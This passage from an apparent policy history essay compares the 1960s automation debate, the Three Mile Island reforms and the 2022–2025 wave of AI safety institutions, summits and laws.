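| A national computer system to match workers with vacancies | Baltimore opened a computerised job bank in 1968 and other cities followed. A national online service ran from 1995 to 2007 |
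| Permanent help for families who had to move to find work | Pilot projects ran in the 1960s but never became a general programme. Some workers who lost jobs to imports could get moving allowances |

The first two proposals were the most expensive. Estimates for a negative income tax ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on how generous it was. Congress later passed two narrower schemes, a guaranteed minimum income for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972 and a tax credit for low-paid parents in 1975. Neither gave a steady income to a healthy 50-year-old worker whose factory had closed.

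The job-matching system was cheap by comparison, and the commission thought it technically feasible. Under one version, any employer could have had a terminal showing the details of every registered job-seeker. But three members warned that the system might fail because employers did not have to list their vacancies. The commission also wanted the federal government to take over the public employment offices, which the states still run, because labour markets crossed state borders.

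Five members, including Reuther and the civil rights leader Whitney Young, regretted that the report lacked urgency. They thought the remaining obstacles were political. By then most politicians were more worried about labour shortages and inflation.

### The training law of 1962

Congress had acted much faster on retraining. Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, ten months after his speech, when unemployment was still above 5.5 per cent. The act paid for courses and gave trainees an allowance. Nearly two million people enrolled before Congress replaced the programme in 1973.

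The contrast with 1966 suggests that alarm helps to pass laws, but retraining was also easier to agree on than an income guarantee. Bell noticed that conservatives liked the structuralist explanation of unemployment because it gave them a reason to oppose deficit spending. On this view, workers lacked skills, and the government could teach them. An income guarantee had no such appeal to people who wanted a smaller budget.

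The programme was small for the problem it addressed. By the commission's figures, 14.1 million people were unemployed at some point in 1964, and between a third and a half of them, roughly 5 to 7 million, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Kennedy had proposed to train several hundred thousand people over four years. In 1966 the commission still called the programme experimental in scale and asked Congress to expand it.

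The commission cited early studies showing that job training's economic benefits alone covered its cost. Later research was more cautious. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter compared the earnings records of people who started classroom courses in 1964 with those of similar workers who had not. Training raised men's earnings by roughly $150 to $500 a year at first, but the gain fell by about half within five years. Women's earnings rose by about $300 to $600 a year, and the increase lasted.

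Ashenfelter also found that trainees' earnings had dropped just before they enrolled. Many would have recovered somewhat without any course, so comparing their pay before and after training overstates the programme's benefit. Even his comparison could not fully rule out that trainees were unusually determined or unlucky. The courses probably helped modestly, and helped women more than men, but they could not do much for a town that had lost its main employer.

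Congress had designed the programme largely for experienced workers whose skills machines had made obsolete. As unemployment fell, companies rehired many of these workers, and officials gave more of the programme's places to poor and young people who had never had a steady job. That was a sensible use of the money in 1966, but it left the country with less practice in helping middle-aged workers change trades.

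### A false alarm or a missed chance?

Conversable Economist concludes that the fear was unfounded, and it is right about the forecast of mass unemployment. The number of employed Americans rose by about 16 million between 1964 and 1975, even though 1975 was a year of deep recession. The Triple Revolution group had mistaken a few years of fast productivity growth and weak demand for a permanent change.

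The American Interest argues instead that when automation began to hurt American industry badly, after the recession of 1973–74, the debate had been over for years and the country was no longer paying attention. The Wilson Quarterly cites an estimate that men's median earnings fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for men who had not finished high school. These figures overstate the lasting decline, because 2009 was a severe recession year. Imports and other changes in the labour market also contributed, and some economists blame trade for most of the lost factory jobs.

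The dispute over causes matters less for preparedness than it might seem. The commission pointed out that the exact reason for a job loss hardly matters to the person who lost the job. Moving allowances, public jobs and an income floor would have helped a laid-off steelworker whether the employer had bought a robot or lost customers to Japanese competitors.

It is harder to show that the recovery caused the neglect. If it did, support for the commission's proposals should have returned when unemployment rose. Support for public jobs did return. Congress funded them in 1971, when unemployment was near 6 per cent, and expanded them after the mid-1970s recession. But Nixon proposed his income floor in August 1969, when unemployment was 3.5 per cent, because he wanted to reform welfare, and the plan failed as unemployment rose. Falling unemployment therefore explains some of the lost interest,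 and cost and disagreements about welfare explain much of the rest.

The commission warned that a short-term rise in defence spending should not lull the country into forgetting the problem, and it justified its proposals by the job losses that continue even in good years. But most public discussion had been about whether machines would cause mass unemployment. Once unemployment fell below 4 per cent, that question seemed settled, and few people outside the affected towns had a reason to keep asking about the job losses that continued.

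## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Americans lost jobs to automation gradually, and no single event made the problem plain to everyone. The nuclear power debate had such an event on 28 March 1979, when part of a reactor melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within about two years, the federal government and the electricity companies had created emergency plans, inspections and training programmes, and much of this still exists.

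### From optimism to protest

President Eisenhower promoted civilian nuclear energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The next year Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In *Three Strikes and Out?*, Ebinger (2016) describes Americans as divided ever since between that hope and the fear that nuclear power is a bargain with the devil. Hope was much more common at first. In *Three Mile Island*, Walker (2003) cites a February 1956 poll in which 69 per cent of respondents had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community.

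Electric utilities were more cautious, because coal was cheap and nobody had proved that reactors could compete with it. That changed after 1963, when General Electric offered to build a plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but attract other customers. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers. Utilities committed to 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, compared with 22 in the previous eleven years. According to Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the low fixed prices and hopes of economies of scale led many utilities to underestimate costs, and they then ordered plants without a fixed price. In early 1973 the AEC expected the country to have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000.

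Opposition to nuclear power grew out of a 1950s argument about fallout from bomb tests, which made many people afraid of even small doses of radiation. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work if a reactor lost its water. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined its campaign the next year. In May 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of a planned plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire.

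Between 1972 and 1976, public attention to nuclear power grew much faster than opposition to it. By one estimate, print coverage grew by 400 per cent over those years. Yet in August 1975, 63 per cent of Americans still supported building more plants and 19 per cent opposed it, and in 1976 Californians voted two to one against a measure to restrict nuclear power.

Each side also publicised genuine converts. Ian Forbes, who had co-written the Union's 1971 criticism of the AEC, decided by 1974 that engineers had solved the cooling problem. Three General Electric engineers resigned in 1976 and called nuclear power a threat to all future generations.

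### What failed, and how much radiation escaped

The reactor heated water under high pressure, and this water passed its heat to a separate loop, where steam drove a turbine. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's safety work in 1975, describes what went wrong:

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying the second loop stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but its fuel kept giving off heat.
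2. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, while instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed.
3. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. No instrument showed how much water covered the fuel, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was misleadingly high.
4. Worried that the pressurizer would fill completely, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The water in the reactor fell below the top of the fuel, which overheated.

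About half the core melted, but nobody knew until engineers examined it in the 1980s. Walker believes officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both had warnings of the problem, but neither effectively alerted other plants. A similar failure began at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but an operator closed a second valve in time. An engineer had also written a report explaining how the water level in a pressurizer could mislead operators.

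The thick containment building kept in most of the radiation. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural sources there gave 100 to 125 a year. Nobody at the edge of the site would have received more than 100 millirem from the accident.

Federal experts predicted that the accident would cause about one additional cancer death among people living within fifty miles. A Columbia University team found no convincing link to cancer, but in 1997 researchers at the University of North Carolina used the same data to argue that the accident had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. A later University of Pittsburgh study followed 32,135 nearby residents through 1998 and found almost no difference between actual and expected cancer deaths. Few instruments were measuring radiation in the first hours,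 so some doubt remains, but the evidence points to a very small effect on physical health.

### Plans for people living nearby

The NRC required the plant's owner to plan only for the area within about two miles of the reactor. The surrounding counties had plans to evacuate people within about five miles. Federal rules did not require a state plan, and Pennsylvania had none that the NRC had approved. Two days into the accident, officials began planning to evacuate everyone within ten miles, and then within twenty, an area with some 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, compared himself and the governor to "blind men staggering around making decisions". The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

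Officials also lacked potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. The Food and Drug Administration could not get enough locally, so it persuaded a company to start production in the middle of the night, without a written contract. The first 11,000 bottles left the factory on Saturday evening, more than three and a half days after the accident began. The state never distributed them because so little iodine had escaped. But if a large release had come on the first day, the drug would have arrived too late to help.

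### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made so many mistakes. It blamed the operators only in part, calling their training "shallow" and criticising the confusing control room, the companies that had ignored earlier problems, and the NRC, which it said sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

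The commission traced many of these failures to overconfidence. Nuclear plants had run for years without any sign of harm to the public, and the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction. The commission found that the NRC and the AEC had given emergency planning a low priority, partly because officials trusted the reactors' safety systems and partly because they did not want to worry the public. This is much more direct evidence that optimism weakened preparedness than the automation debate provides, because these officials were responsible for the plans.

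The White House accepted 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations. It rejected a proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

### What the government and industry built

| Change | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-planning rule, August 1980 | Made new operating licences depend on a satisfactory plan. Plans had to cover direct exposure to radiation within about 10 miles and contaminated food within about 50 | Large plants kept these zones. Since 2023 the NRC has let developers of small reactors propose smaller ones |
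| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), January 1980 | Set standards for plants, inspected them and rated their management | Still operates |
| Operator training, from 1979 | Brought in stricter licensing for senior operators and more practice on simulators | INPO later created an academy to accredit training programmes |
| Resident inspectors, expanded from 1979 | Placed NRC staff at every operating plant | Still at every plant |
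| NRC office for analysing operating data, 1979 | Looked for warnings like the one from Davis-Besse | Closed in 1999, when other NRC offices took over its work |

INPO was the most unusual of these. Utility executives realised that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry, and they wanted to limit government involvement in plant management. They gave INPO $11 million for its first year and planned a staff of 200. It could not fine anyone, so it relied on pressure from other executives, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". In 1987 it emerged that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania regularly slept on duty. The NRC closed the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the owner's board to replace the company's top executives. The case showed that INPO could punish poor management, although its inspections had failed to prevent it.

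There is reasonable evidence that plants became safer. Walker reports that several safety indicators improved steadily after the mid-1980s, including automatic emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation doses. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output every year from 1979 to 1987, more than 70 per cent from 1991, and 88 per cent in 2003. But the industry was also gaining experience, so these trends cannot show how much each reform contributed. Walker was the NRC's historian, and the NRC is judging its own work when it credits the reforms with making reactors safer.

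The lack of another accident on this scale is weaker evidence that reactors became safer than it seems. The agency's annual counts add up to about 540 years of reactor operation before 1979 and about 2,500 from 1979 to 2003. Even if the risk per year of operation had never changed, a single accident would have had nearly a one-in-five chance of happening in the earlier period.

Enforcement was also less secure than the new institutions. It grew after the accident but came under attack from a Republican Congress in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

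### Did the accident end reactor building?

In July 1977, 69 per cent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants and 21 per cent disapproved. When pollsters repeated the question a week after the Three Mile Island accident, 46 per cent approved and 41 per cent disapproved. Some of this shift may have come before the accident, since a separate series of Harris polls shows support falling only from 57 per cent in October 1978 to 52 per cent in April 1979. Most people opposed closing the existing plants. Opposition to new ones reached 78 per cent in one poll after the much worse Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union in 1986.

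Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, quotes a 2006 magazine article describing the "received wisdom" that the American nuclear industry began its long decline immediately after the accident. The Energy Information Administration's figures contradict this:

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors licensed for full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 88 | 0 | 12 |
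| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 38 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 41 |

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident. The oil crisis of 1973 raised fuel costs and worsened inflation, which made borrowing for construction more expensive. A weak economy also slowed growth in electricity demand. In the second half of 1974 utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. About 43 per cent of the cancellations in the table came before 1979, close to the 40 per cent that Hultman and Koomey (2013) give for 1960 to 2010. Construction continued after 1979, and 51 more reactors received full-power licences by 1996.

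The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37, though regulation was never the only reason. The industry was already in serious trouble before the accident, which did not cause the collapse but made recovery harder and may have helped to keep orders at zero.

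### Why the reforms lasted

Three Mile Island was a sudden local emergency that fits even Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event. The policy window was open before the NRC adopted its new rule. In May 1979, Hendrie told a congressional subcommittee that nobody still needed persuading about emergency planning.

Some important proposals were also ready before the accident, so the NRC could adopt or expand them afterwards. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended the 10-mile and 50-mile zones in December 1978, three months before the accident, and the NRC had started its resident inspector programme in 1977. Despite public alarm, not every proposal passed. In three close votes in July 1979, the Senate rejected a proposal to let the NRC write emergency plans for states that refused to cooperate.

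The reforms lasted because they did not depend on continued public attention. Utilities had to keep their emergency plans in order to hold their licences, and they funded INPO to protect their own investments. The recommendations of the 1966 automation commission, by contrast, had needed Congress to keep paying for public jobs and income support. Fear of nuclear power lasted too, especially after Chernobyl. The national controversy nevertheless became less urgent in the 1990s, Walker notes, but the inspectors and INPO remained.

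### The cost of the alarm

Critics of the response argue that it made nuclear power too expensive and left the country burning more coal. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, says in *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* that many new rules sharply raised the cost of unfinished reactors. Walker agrees that the rules added significantly to costs. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. The Energy Information Administration explained in 1983 that such delays and extra costs could lead a utility to choose coal, since a coal plant took less time to build.

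Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths if its growth had continued. But they start from the goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, which was unrealistic well before the accident. By 1978 the Department of Energy expected at most 500 reactors and perhaps only 200, and utilities ordered 259 from 1953 to 2003.

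The 71 reactors that utilities cancelled from 1979 onwards give a more realistic upper limit. If they had been as large as the average reactor cancelled by 1982 and had run as well as existing plants did in 1990, they could have supplied about 15 per cent of the country's electricity that year. The accident's actual effect must have been smaller, because utilities abandoned many of these reactors for lack of demand or money. The Energy Information Administration also expected that the cancelled plants, if finished, would mainly have replaced oil and gas. Even so, a fraction of their output could have replaced a good deal of coal, whose pollution shortens lives gradually and over a wide area, with no sudden accident to draw attention to it.

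## From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit, 2022 to 2023

The alarm about AI in 2023 followed the release of a popular product, ChatGPT. There had been no AI accident comparable to the Three Mile Island meltdown, which preceded the alarm about nuclear power in 1979. Even so, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm. Governments had no accident to investigate, so they relied heavily on warnings from experts, who disagreed about which dangers mattered most.

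### Early reactions to ChatGPT

Online discussion of ChatGPT began to turn more critical within weeks of its release on 30 November 2022. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million people posted about ChatGPT up to 1 February 2023. A language model labelled each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT, and in a manual check 87 per cent of the labels were right. About 31 per cent of the tweets were positive, 51 per cent neutral and 18 per cent negative.

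People whose jobs required programming tended to join the discussion early, and those in mathematical jobs were more positive than average. People who wrote for a living joined later and were less enthusiastic. On 10 December one user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and art directors responded angrily. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the tone soured mainly because sceptics arrived, and that few early enthusiasts changed their minds.

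Their main evidence is that people who started tweeting about ChatGPT later were less positive on average. This fits their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because averaging each person's tweets would hide any change in that person's opinion between December and January. The data also stop seven weeks before the first prominent call for a pause.

### The call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if companies refused. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

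The signatories also asked governments for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-generated content, legal liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading developer agreed to the pause.

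For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope that the pause would happen, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed despite disagreeing with "almost every line". Some signatories wanted to alert regulators and the public, and others hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

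This group was small and self-selected, but its replies show why the 31,810 signatures on the institute's page are a poor measure of how many experts feared extinction.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter statement. Its single sentence urged the world to take the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories.

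The statement did not call for a law, a pause or a budget. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that its organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice such fears. Because the statement was so general, company heads could sign it without promising to do anything differently.

Some of these people had recently changed their minds. Hinton, who left Google that May, told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Others had raised the concern years earlier. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, published a book about the danger in 2017, and Russell published one in 2019.

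Much of the change in 2023 was therefore in who was paying attention to AI. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, later called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", comparing it to the Soviet satellite that shocked American politicians in 1957.

### Present harms and moral panics

Some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had warned about large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals.

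DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* said that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies using automated systems. It urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

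Others thought the alarm was the problem. In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called the fear of AI a moral panic like those that had greeted electric lighting, cars and the internet. He also accused some executives of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors.

The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges", and noted that it had supported the EU's AI Act. It admitted that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task, but thought the consequences of being right would be profound. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise called for action on misinformation and malicious use as well as the risk of extinction. Tegmark dismissed a separate suspicion that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor,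 saying that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

People can worry about both kinds of harm, but ministers have limited time, so the critics could be right that focusing on extinction takes attention from other harms, even if the risk of extinction is real. What governments did next only partly supports the critics. The Bletchley summit concentrated on the most advanced models, but the EU's bill also had strict rules for AI used in hiring and welfare decisions, and the British government planned to test models for bias and harm to privacy.

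Andreessen was right that people have often panicked about new technologies, but that history doesn't show whether a particular warning is false. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer correctly warned that pressurizer readings could be misleading.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) criticise both optimists and pessimists in *Creating certainty where there is none*. They treat an issue as politicised when it attracts more attention, involves more people and divides opinion. They closely read 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release, and classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as presenting several views.

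The researchers found that commentators often described AI as acting by itself, which hid the people who build and manage it. Many also wrote about the future in ways that left voters little to decide. The researchers chose the texts by hand, so their numbers don't measure how common each view was. Their point about voters is still useful for judging the institutions that followed, because governments and companies could choose how much power to give those institutions.

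### What the new institutions could do

In November 2022, no government in the G7 group of rich democracies had a team able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Britain set out to build the first in April 2023, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The table compares the main institutions created in the following months.

| Institution | Power to obtain information | Power to stop a model | Money or staff |
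|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company tested its own models | Only the company itself | Set by each company |
| US reporting duties, October 2023 | Could require reports on the largest models | None | No money of their own |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Relied on companies' promises of access | None | £100 million to start |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | None of its own | None | $10 million, approved in March 2024 |
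| EU rules for general-purpose models, agreed in December 2023 | Could require documents and test models | Could order a company to withdraw one | A planned office of more than 140 people |

### The first company frameworks

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven leading American companies, which included testing models before release. Anthropic went further on 19 September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a leading developer. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. At each level, it would test for particular dangerous abilities and put stronger protections in place. The company promised that if a model became too capable for its existing protections, it would pause until those protections were strong enough.

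The British government encouraged other developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament. OpenAI followed in December with a draft Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and help with making weapons, and would not release a model that still rated above medium after adding safeguards.

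These frameworks gave companies the written plans they had lacked. The pause letter had called for independent audits, but the companies chose the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the rules themselves. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry at least gave INPO inspectors who could visit every plant. The Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies founded in July 2023, had no inspectors.

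### Bletchley and the British institute

Britain convened the summit to decide the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, and both the United States and China attended.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The participants agreed to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. They did not agree to binding duties or a pause in AI development.

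A smaller session on the second day produced a more specific plan. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) states that tests should happen before and after release. The list of participants did not include China.

The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's first priorities: models' potential for misuse, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and whether people could lose control of them. The government also commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety.

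The institute had priority access to public supercomputers. The government promised to keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. This was more secure than a one-year grant, but a later government could still decide that the institute no longer needed the money.

The UK government also said that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not decide whether models could be released. If its researchers found a dangerous ability in a model, they could warn the company and ministers but could not stop the release. The government wanted to learn more about the technology before deciding how to regulate it. That was reasonable for a new field, but it left the institute dependent on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested.

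### Reporting duties without a new law

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the summit. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the largest models (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence.

Companies would have to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The tests would cover biological weapons, hacking, online influence and a model's ability to copy itself.

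Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report it. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, could train a reportable model in about eleven and a half days. Officials could learn from these reports where such a model might be trained before the training began.

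The order gave the government information, but no power to approve or reject a model. Its survival also depended on who was president, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as CounselStack records.

The US AI Safety Institute began with much less money than the British one. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's job was to develop standards and provide places to test models (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023).

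Congress approved the first $10 million in March 2024 (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in the following year's budget (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). But Congress had also cut NIST's overall budget, and the agency had to freeze hiring (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The freeze made it harder to recruit people for the new work the government had given the agency.

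### Why Brussels legislated and Washington did not

Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. That autumn, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings with executives, researchers and campaigners. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing system in September, but Congress passed no general AI law.

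The EU was already working on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). The European Parliament was still working on its own version when ChatGPT appeared, so its members could add rules for general-purpose models without starting a new law, as the Berkman Klein Center (2023) explained. They postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April 2023 so they could rethink the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.

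ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose AI systems more urgent, but European officials already knew about them. National governments had been debating how to treat them before ChatGPT's release, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*. Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that some experts had recommended covering them when work on the AI Act began. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the act, said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in autumn 2022 the Council had still thought it too early to regulate them.

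The new rules nearly failed anyway. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. They proposed that developers publish information about safety tests, with no penalties at first for failing to do so. Several technology companies supported them, while one member of the Parliament called the proposal "a declaration of war", according to GZERO Media. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that gave general-purpose models a separate set of rules, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes.

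Those rules are in Articles 51 to 56 of the act. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the act also binds companies outside the EU if their systems affect people inside it. Developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work and publish a summary of the data used to train them. If a model could pose a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

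The act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). This is a tenth of Biden's main threshold. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a model trained with that many would fall under the stricter European rules but not the American reporting duty.

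This contrast fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, since the EU had a draft, officials assigned to it and a timetable for negotiations. But a draft alone would not have been enough in Washington, where different parties controlled the two houses of Congress in 2023 and members disagreed about whether AI needed a new regulator.

The EU was also lucky with its timing. If it had finished the act a year earlier, legislators would have had to reopen it to add these rules. MLex warned of the opposite danger, that politicians might rewrite AI laws whenever a new advance caused excitement.

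The EU already had a draft AI Act when ChatGPT was released, but the law adopted in June 2024 did not impose duties on general-purpose models until August 2025, almost three years after the release. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking those duties until August 2026.

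## From safety summits to talk of a bubble, 2024 to 2025

Prominent debate about AI changed direction twice in the two years after the Bletchley summit. First, between late 2024 and mid-2025, several governments that had treated AI mainly as a danger began to treat it as a prize. Then, in August 2025, investors and commentators started to doubt that the technology was as good as its makers had promised. These changes rested on nearly opposite beliefs, though both can look like a general loss of interest in safety. A government that wants to win a race for AI must think AI is powerful, while many of those who saw a bubble suspected that it was overrated.

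### California's vetoed safety bill

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models before release, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, an early version would have created a new state body to enforce the rules, but lawmakers replaced it with a board inside an existing agency.

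OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom did support other AI regulation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he said he had signed 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, though these mainly concerned deepfakes and the use of people's likenesses.

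Newsom's argument about size gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's threshold. But a year after the veto, Newsom signed a law that also singled out models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, so this objection was probably not decisive.

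### Washington, Paris and the renamed institutes

The safety summits continued at first. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit.

The largest change came with a new American president. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office and signed a replacement three days later. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

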